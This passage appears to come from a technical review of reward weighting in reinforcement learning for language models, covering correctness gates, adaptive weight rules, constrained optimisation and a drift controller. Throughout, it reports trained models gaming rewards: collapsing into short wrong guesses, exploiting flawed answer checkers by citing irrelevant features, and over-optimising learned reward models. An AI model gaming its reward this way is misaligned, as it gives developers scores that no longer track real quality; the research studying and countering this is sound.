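Gating also reduced accuracy in the brevity test. Accuracy on single answers fell from 0.503 with correctness alone to 0.438 with TAG on the 4B model, and from 0.310 to 0.282 on the 1.7B model. On the 1.7B model, 39% of TAG's responses were short and wrong, even though such responses earned nothing. The bonus made the model write shorter solutions in general, and some of them failed. Accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 for values of $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 4.

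TAG also does not help with problems that the model cannot yet solve. If every answer in a group is wrong, every score is zero and the group has no effect on the update. This prevents the takeover, but it also stops an auxiliary reward from guiding the model towards its first correct answers, for instance by teaching it a format that the checking program can read.

### Conditioned rewards in GDPO

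Liu and colleagues had already tested a very similar gate in January 2026, in their work on GDPO. They found that lowering the weight of an easy reward did not reliably make the model prioritize a harder one, so they set the easy reward to zero unless the harder one reached a chosen threshold.

In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a response earned the length reward only if it was correct and no longer than 4,000 tokens. With a weight of 1 on the correctness reward $R_P$ and $w$ on the conditioned length reward $R_P R_A$, the sum is $R_P(1+wR_A)$. This is TAG's reward with $\lambda=w$, apart from a constant factor that GRPO removes. Their GRPO runs with this reward therefore tested the same gate before TAG did, but without the procedure for choosing an anchor.

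GDPO normalises the two rewards separately, which changes the size of the advantages. If only correct answers can earn the format reward, a wrong answer still can't have a higher advantage than a correct one, because the correct answer scores at least as well on both rewards. Without that restriction, separate normalisation with equal weights gave a correct but badly formatted response in the earlier group of eight an advantage of −0.82, and wrong but well-formatted answers −0.31. With it, the same responses get about 0.11 and −0.89.

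Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model derived from DeepSeek-R1 with both versions of the length reward. The table gives averages, in percent, over five mathematics tests. Before training, the model's accuracy was 68.0%, and 54.2% of its responses exceeded the length limit.

| Length reward and its weight | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
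| Ordinary, 1 | 68.3 | 0.9 | 68.8 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary, 0.25 | 68.8 | 2.1 | 69.3 | 1.6 |
| Conditioned, 1 | 68.3 | 10.7 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| Conditioned, 0.25 | 70.6 | 20.2 | 71.2 | 13.8 |

With GRPO and a weight of 1, making the length reward conditional caused many more responses to exceed the length limit and did not improve average accuracy. With GDPO, it raised average accuracy by 1.6 points. The gain was largest on AIME, where accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, compared with 55.4% before training. The share of overlong AIME responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The weight had a clearer effect when the reward was conditional. Under GRPO, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 raised the share of overlong AIME responses from 29.2% to 51.2% with the conditional reward, but only from 2.1% to 4.9% with the ordinary one.

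The ordinary length reward did much less damage here than brevity did in Li and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy on the 1.5B model dipped while the length reward was rising, then recovered, and none of the models began giving bare guesses. The 4,000-token limit left room for a full solution to most problems, and the models could already solve many of them. In terms of the three-action model, both $\eta$ and $\rho$ were probably high. Conditioning also made the early dip smaller on the 7B model.

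### Whether an adaptive rule would act in time

Li and colleagues did not test a hypergradient rule or a saturation-based rule, so any claim about how these rules would perform in their experiments is an inference. The most useful evidence is the Lagrangian run, because it lowered the auxiliary weight during training. The weight fell to zero within about twenty steps of the auxiliary reward passing its target, and the model then trained on correctness alone but never recovered.

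By then, the model's answers varied too little for it to learn from them. At the end of the 4B brevity run, accuracy on single answers was 0.206 and pass@4 was 0.222. The gap is so small that the four answers to a problem must nearly always have been all right or all wrong, and only 2% to 6% of problems had a mix. Even on those problems, the difference was mostly between better and worse guesses, so the correctness reward had almost no reasoning to reinforce. An adaptive rule would have to take effect while the model still sampled full solutions.

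The headroom rule in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* responds faster than the Lagrangian method because it recalculates the weights for every batch. But its early correction would be too weak in the brevity test. The untrained 4B model was correct 4.9% of the time and short 1.1% of the time, so with $\gamma=1$ and equal starting weights, correctness would get 49% of the weight. If half the responses were short and 15% were correct, it would get 63%. It would reach 94% only when about 95% of responses were short and 20% were correct, and by then most responses would probably be guesses. The final normalisation across the batch could weaken the correction further. If no group in a batch contained both right and wrong answers, that step would cancel the brevity weight, as GRPO does within a single group.

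The same rule could make matters worse in the negative-answer test. With equal weights, the 30-billion-parameter model was about as accurate as with correctness-only training for most of the run, but then its accuracy collapsed to 0.044. Suppose that before the collapse it was correct 70% of the time and gave negative answers 5% of the time. Correctness would then have a headroom of 0.30 and the negative-answer reward 0.95, so the rule would give correctness only 24% of the weight. The coefficient of variation used in SAW would give it 13%. Both rules would favor the negative-answer reward because it is still low, although a model can raise it much further only by giving wrong answers. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* acknowledges that its rule has no constraint to preserve an objective the model has already learned.

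Wang and colleagues' hypergradient rule would probably react even later. It gives weight to components with large, consistent gradients, and an easy auxiliary reward has such a gradient while it is taking over. The weight on correctness could then reach zero within about ten steps, as in the earlier example with signals of 2, 10 and 6. After the takeover, responses would be nearly identical and both gradients small, so the weight on correctness would recover slowly, if at all. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the format rewards also saturated early, but a well-formatted response can still contain a full solution, so correct answers kept appearing and a late correction could still help.

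A rule that detects the conflict might do better. CTWA, which Lu and Jiang designed to counter cross-objective interference, raises the weight on correctness when the covariance between the correctness reward and the advantages is below a target. It would do this from the first steps of the brevity test. But with their settings the weight would grow by only about 1% per step, and under GRPO the weight would still have no effect in groups without a correct answer.

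An adaptive rule could also be combined with a gate. Timing would then matter much less, because a wrong answer gets no reward at any weight. But the gate would change the statistics the rule uses. A brevity reward conditioned on correctness can never average more than the correctness reward, so its headroom is always at least as large. With equal starting weights, the headroom rule would therefore always give brevity at least half of the weight. That may put more pressure on the length of correct answers than the developer wants, though it could not make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

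## Over-optimisation of the primary reward, and weights set by constraints

Gates and adaptive rules that protect the primary reward help only while that reward measures what the developer wants. A gate rewards any response that the checker wrongly accepts, and an adaptive rule can give the primary reward nearly all the weight once the auxiliary rewards saturate. Suppose the primary reward comes from a learned model and averages 0.5, while format and brevity average 0.98 and 0.97. With equal starting weights, the headroom rule with $\gamma=1$ puts 91% of the weight on the learned model. Under Wang and colleagues' hypergradient rule, the primary reward's weight rises from 1/3 to 1 in 50 steps if its signal is 2 and the other two signals are zero.

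This shift need not make the updates larger, because normalisation largely fixes their size, but it reduces how much the other rewards counteract the learned model. Suppose padding an answer raises the learned model's score by 0.1 and lowers the brevity score by 0.3. Padding lowers the weighted sum until the learned model's weight reaches three times brevity's, and raises it beyond that point. If padding spreads, the average brevity score falls and the headroom rule restores some of brevity's weight. But a confident false claim may not lower the format or brevity scores, in which case the rule would not correct it.

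### How a rising score can mean worse answers

Over-optimisation means raising a measured reward past the point where it still tracks what the developer wants. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it more strictly, as a regime where increasing the measured reward lowers the true reward.

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judge. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then trained language models against those. The judge's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the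 trained and the original policy, the judge's score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=\exp(\alpha/\beta-1)$. At about 2.7 times that distance, the formula gives a score no better than before training.

Random noise in the reward model does not explain the fall. If the measured reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the true reward would rise by half a point for each point of measured gain and would never decline. Larger reward models reached higher peaks in true reward. Larger policies did not over-optimise more than smaller ones. A penalty for drifting from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their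 settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Programs that check answers can fail in a similar way. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, and the researchers could compute exactly which ones mattered. The true reward measured whether the model cited those features and no others. One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't penalise irrelevant ones. Another measured only how many of the relevant features the model cited, and a third checked only the decision. The model's true score before training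 was 0.731.

| Checker used in training | Checker's final score | True final score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | the same as the true score | 0.871 |
| Cited features are enough | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Relevant features cited | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Under the first flawed checker, the model learned to cite seven or eight features when about three mattered. The decision-only checker saturated almost at once, and 137 of its 150 training steps gave no learning signal. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues found that the decision-only checker preferred the worse of two explanations half the time, and the first flawed checker did so 21% of the time. The first flawed checker still did more damage, because its reward kept varying between responses. It did worse than the exact reward in all ten replication runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them, though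 the size of the loss varied. Training with a language model as judge, which was also an imperfect checker, did about as well as training with the exact reward.

A checker's error rate poorly predicts the damage it will do. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) holds the rate of wrongly accepted answers fixed and varies how many prompts share the same accepted wrong answer. It reports that this sharing can either suppress reward hacking or amplify it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a language model's checker score rose while the correctness of its answers fell, and that an audit-based correction reversed the trend.

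A headroom rule offers limited protection here. It would reduce the flawed checker's weight at a score of 0.94, which looks nearly saturated. But if the format reward averages 0.99, the checker still has six times as much headroom and keeps 86% of the weight.

### Finding the point where a reward stops helping

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) set a limit for each reward and adjust the weights to keep the scores near those limits. Each limit, which they call a proxy point, is the value beyond which raising the reward lowers the result on a trusted evaluation. They say theirs is, as far as they know, the first study of over-optimisation with several reward models combined.

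Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched a reference reply in words and phrasing. The other was 1 if a classifier assigned the line and the reference the same intent, such as asking or informing, and 0 otherwise. The trusted evaluation averaged six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the reference and three of variety. The researchers chose these measures because both rewards could be over-optimised with respect to them, and did not intend the measures to represent human preferences. The experiment can therefore test whether the method controls over-optimisation, but it is a weak guide to how often the problem occurs.

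They first trained on each reward separately, with five runs per reward. For both rewards, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from the two rewards together. The surface peaked at a different pair of reward values from the two separate peaks, and they attribute this difference to correlation between the rewards.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Let $a$ and $b$ be the gains on two rewards, and let true quality be

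$$Q=2a+2b-a^2-b^2-ab,$$

where the last term represents a flaw that the two rewards share. If training raises only $a$, quality peaks at $a=1$. If $b$ rises half as fast as $a$, the peak moves down to about 0.86, and if they rise together, it is at 0.67. Setting both limits at 1, as separate runs would suggest, gives a quality of 1, while limits of 0.67 give 1.33.

In the experiment, limits from the joint surface also worked better than limits from the separate peaks, which shows that developers should look for the limits jointly. However, Moskovitz and colleagues studied only one pair of rewards this way and did not vary the correlation between them, so the result does not show how far a given correlation will move the limits.

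### Lagrange multipliers as reward weights

The method treats the limits as constraints. In its most successful form, the model stays as close as possible to the original model while each reward's average $v_i$ equals its limit $\theta_i$. A Lagrange multiplier $\mu_i$ is a number attached to each constraint that changes for as long as the constraint is not met. Moskovitz and colleagues pass it through a function $f$ that keeps it within bounds, and use $f(\mu_i)$ as the reward's weight. One update with step size $\eta$ is

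$$\mu_i\leftarrow\mu_i+\eta\,(\theta_i-v_i)\,f'(\mu_i).$$

For equality constraints, $f$ is the hyperbolic tangent, which lies between −1 and 1. If the intent reward, whose limit was 0.48, has $\mu=0.2$ and $\eta=10$, its weight is about 0.20. If the average score is 0.44, $\mu$ rises to 0.58 and the weight to 0.53, so training pushes harder towards matching intents. If the average is 0.52, both $\mu$ and the weight fall to about −0.18. Training then lowers the intent score, which no rule with nonnegative weights can do directly.

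A second form requires each reward to reach its limit but allows it to go higher. Here $f$ is the sigmoid function, whose values lie between 0 and 1. At the same starting point, the weight is 0.55, and an average of 0.52 reduces it only to 0.53. The weight can approach zero but never becomes negative, so the score can keep rising past its limit. The intent reward did so, and Moskovitz and colleagues suggest this is one reason this form ended slightly behind the equality version.

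Both forms gave higher evaluation scores than PPO with fixed weights. The comparison is fairer than most in this field because Moskovitz and colleagues chose the fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they had used to find the limits. Raising or lowering the limits by 10% made the results worse. A third form, which maximised the rewards while holding them below their limits, did less well. Its objective conflicted with its constraints, and its weights swung widely.

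Such swings are a general weakness of the method. The theory guarantees that, under idealised conditions, the averages of the policies and multipliers over training converge, but the final policy may still oscillate. A multiplier also adjusts late, since it can keep rising until the score reaches its limit. Moskovitz and colleagues used almost no momentum in the multiplier updates because weights otherwise stayed high for too long after the model met a constraint. When they trained for three times as long, the equality version maintained its performance better than fixed weights on average. But one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the usual training time, and its METEOR score fell below the limit, along with a fall in the evaluation score.

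Finding the limits beforehand takes several runs, so they also tried searching for them during a single run with Nelder–Mead, a method that needs no gradients. With two rewards, it keeps three pairs of limits and replaces the worst by reflecting it through the midpoint of the other two. If the better pairs are (0.46, 0.21) and (0.48, 0.23) and the worst is (0.44, 0.20), the next pair is (0.50, 0.24). The model trains until it reaches those scores, and the trusted evaluation then determines whether to keep the pair. With three rewards, this search beat fixed weights chosen from 15 trial runs while using about a third as many training steps in total. However, the range of reachable limits was small, so some of the initial guesses may already have been good, and at least one search with two rewards settled on a local peak.

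Later tests of multipliers on language models have had mixed results. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, a Lagrangian method ended slightly more accurate than CTWA on two models, but the Lagrangian rule in Li and colleagues' brevity test reacted too late to prevent the collapse. That rule used a preset limit on an auxiliary reward, without measuring where the reward stopped being useful, so its failure is not direct evidence against Moskovitz and colleagues' way of choosing limits.

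GRPO would probably make the oscillation worse if the penalty for drifting from the original model stays outside the reward. In groups where only one reward component varies, normalising the weighted sum cancels the size of that component's weight but keeps its sign. As a multiplier crosses zero, the update in those groups would therefore switch from fully encouraging the component to fully discouraging it. Normalising each component before applying its weight avoids this abrupt switch within a group.

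### A controller that watches for drift

Developers often don't have a trusted evaluation for setting limits. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, instead watch for a change in the balance between reward components. Their rewards come from a model that compares pairs of responses on three dimensions. The model learns these dimensions from preference data, and they correspond only roughly to qualities such as accuracy or safety. As in GDPO, the method normalises the dimensions separately before adding them.

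The controller measures each dimension's share of the variance between responses before this normalisation. With $\alpha_l^{(0)}$ for dimension $l$'s share at the start and $\alpha_l^{(t)}$ for its share at step $t$, the drift is

$$D(t)=\sum_l\alpha_l^{(t)}\log\frac{\alpha_l^{(t)}}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}.$$

Umer and colleagues expect that when a model exploits one dimension, the variance will concentrate there. While the drift exceeds 0.20, the controller multiplies each dimension's weight by $(\alpha_l^{(0)}/\alpha_l^{(t)})^{0.5}$ and rescales the weights to average 1. It also raises the penalty for moving away from the reference model, by 50% at each update, up to 20 times its starting value.

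If the shares start at 1/3 each and move to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the drift is 0.46, so the controller acts. After one update, the dominant dimension's weight is 0.45 and the other two weights are 1.27. From equal shares, one dimension has to reach about 64% of the variance before the controller acts, if the other two remain equal. Once the drift is back below the limit, the weights and the penalty slowly return to normal. At 1% per update, the penalty would take about 300 updates to fall from its maximum to its starting value.

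Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for five epochs (passes through the training prompts) with preference models of two sizes. The table gives win rates in percent against GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the answers, and the win rates include a correction for its preference for long ones.

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
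|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Off | 45.39 | 48.62 | 47.13 | 43.85 | 39.27 |
| 2B | On | 45.62 | 48.93 | 51.08 | 50.81 | 50.18 |
| 8B | Off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| 8B | On | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

Without the controller, win rates rose for two epochs and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. With it, they stayed close to their peak, and by the fifth epoch they were higher than without it by 10.9 points for the smaller preference model and 8.7 for the larger one. Much of this difference comes from avoiding the later decline. For the larger model, the best checkpoint scored 56.84 with the controller and 55.92 without it, and the one without it came two epochs earlier. A developer who could evaluate each epoch and stop at the peak would therefore lose less than a point by training without the controller. For the smaller model, the gap between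 the best checkpoints was 2.5 points.

The cause of the benefit is also unclear. The controller changes both the dimension weights and the drift penalty, and Umer and colleagues switched the two on and off together. After three epochs without the controller, the final drift was 0.18 with the smaller preference model and 0.11 with the larger one, both below the 0.20 that triggers the controller. Yet by then the win rate was almost four points higher with the controller. The drift may have crossed the limit earlier and fallen back. Differences between runs may also have contributed, because the table gives one figure per setting and the larger model did two points better without the controller at epoch 2.

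Variance can also concentrate for good reasons. When Umer and colleagues lowered the trigger to 0.05, the win rate after three epochs was 52.44, slightly worse than without a controller. They attribute this to the controller suppressing useful learning. Ordinary saturation would cause the same problem if developers applied the controller to correctness and format. Once format saturates, its variance shrinks and correctness accounts for most of the total. The controller would treat this as drift and move weight back to format, whereas DVAO would move weight to correctness because it favours components with more variance.

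### What a headroom rule fails to protect

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* derives when its headroom rule will lower a reward that is already saturated. With $\tilde w_k$ for the adjusted weights and $g_k$ for the gradient from component $k$'s normalised advantages, a small step lowers component $a$'s training objective if

$$\tilde w_a\|g_a\|^2+\sum_{k\ne a}\tilde w_k\,g_a\cdot g_k<0.$$

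Suppose brevity's gradient has length 1 and its inner product with accuracy's gradient is −0.6. At equal weights, brevity improves because $1-0.6$ is positive. If the headroom is 0.05 for brevity and 0.5 for accuracy, and $\gamma=1$, the weighted sum is $0.05-0.3=-0.25$, so brevity gets worse. Its headroom and weight then grow. If the gradients stayed the same, the decline would stop at a brevity score of 0.7, where brevity's headroom of 0.3 offsets the −0.3 from accuracy. Accuracy's headroom and the conflict between the gradients determine that level, and the developer may want a different one.

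The 7-billion-parameter model trained for correct and short answers had the following average scores on DeepScaleR. Each row after the first averages three runs.

| Method | Correctness | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.327 | 0.419 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.25$ | 0.476 | 0.986 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.485 | 0.966 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.75$ | 0.533 | 0.923 |
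| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=1$ | 0.540 | 0.899 |

Moving from GDPO to $\gamma=0.75$ raised correctness by 0.085 and lowered the length reward by 0.074. Increasing $\gamma$ to 1 added only 0.007 to correctness, which is within the variation between runs, and lowered the length reward by another 0.024. The length reward remained far above its starting value in every case. The training curves suggest that the model stopped short of the maximum length reward, rather than learning brevity and then losing it. In the coding experiment, SA-MRPO produced slightly more programs with errors than GDPO on two test sets (9.9% against 8.5%, and 9.0% against 8.6%) and the same share on a third (15.5%).

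A faulty auxiliary reward can continue to receive weight after the model has nothing left to learn from it. If a bug sets the length reward to zero for 30% of responses, a model whose answers are all short enough averages only 0.7, so the measured headroom never falls below 0.3.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* tested this kind of fault on a 3-billion-parameter model by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed random 10% or 30% of possible responses. Without the fault, training raised correctness from 21.35% by 9.9 to 11.7 points, depending on the method. The last column below is a calculation for the 30% fault. It assumes that correctness is 32%, that every response is short enough, and that each group has the same average scores as the batch.

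| Method | Change in correctness, 10% fault | Change in correctness, 30% fault | Calculated weight on faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.75$ | +0.1 | −2.1 | 35% |
| SAW | −0.4 | −2.3 | 31% |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.25$ | −0.1 | −2.7 | 45% |
| GDPO | −0.2 | −5.9 | 50% |
| DVAO | −0.2 | −10.2 | 50% |

The 10% fault made almost no difference. With the 30% fault, the rules that gave the faulty reward less weight lost less accuracy. DVAO lost nearly everything it had gained from training, possibly because it gives the faulty reward all the weight in groups where correctness does not vary. These are single runs, so the order of the closest results means little. SA-MRPO lost less accuracy than GDPO, but at $\gamma=0.75$ it would still give the faulty reward about a third of the weight, compared with 4% if the fault were absent and length averaged 0.99.

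### Thresholds and maximum scores

The headroom rule requires the highest possible score, while a constraint requires a target score. The two may both be 1 for a format reward, but they can be far apart for a learned reward model. In Moskovitz and colleagues' experiment, the intent reward stopped being useful at 0.48, although its maximum was 1. At that score, a constraint's multiplier would stop raising the weight on intent, but a headroom rule with $\gamma=1$ and a format reward averaging 0.98 would give intent 96% of the weight.

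The maximum score is usually known from the reward's definition, but some learned reward models have no fixed maximum, so the developer has to choose one, and that choice affects the weights. Finding a threshold requires a more trustworthy measure, such as human ratings or a stricter checker. Moskovitz and colleagues took 20 such measurements per run, but the fitted surface kept its basic shape with only five. For a large model, a few rounds of human rating may cost much less than another training run.

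A developer could also measure headroom in the headroom rule from the threshold instead of the maximum. With a threshold of 0.48, an intent score of 0.44 leaves a headroom of 0.08 as a share of the usable range, and the weight reaches zero at 0.48. This rule should oscillate less than a multiplier because it uses only the current score, while a multiplier accumulates past violations. But it cannot push a score back down if another reward has raised it above the threshold. The developer would also need to set a new threshold whenever they added or removed a correlated reward.
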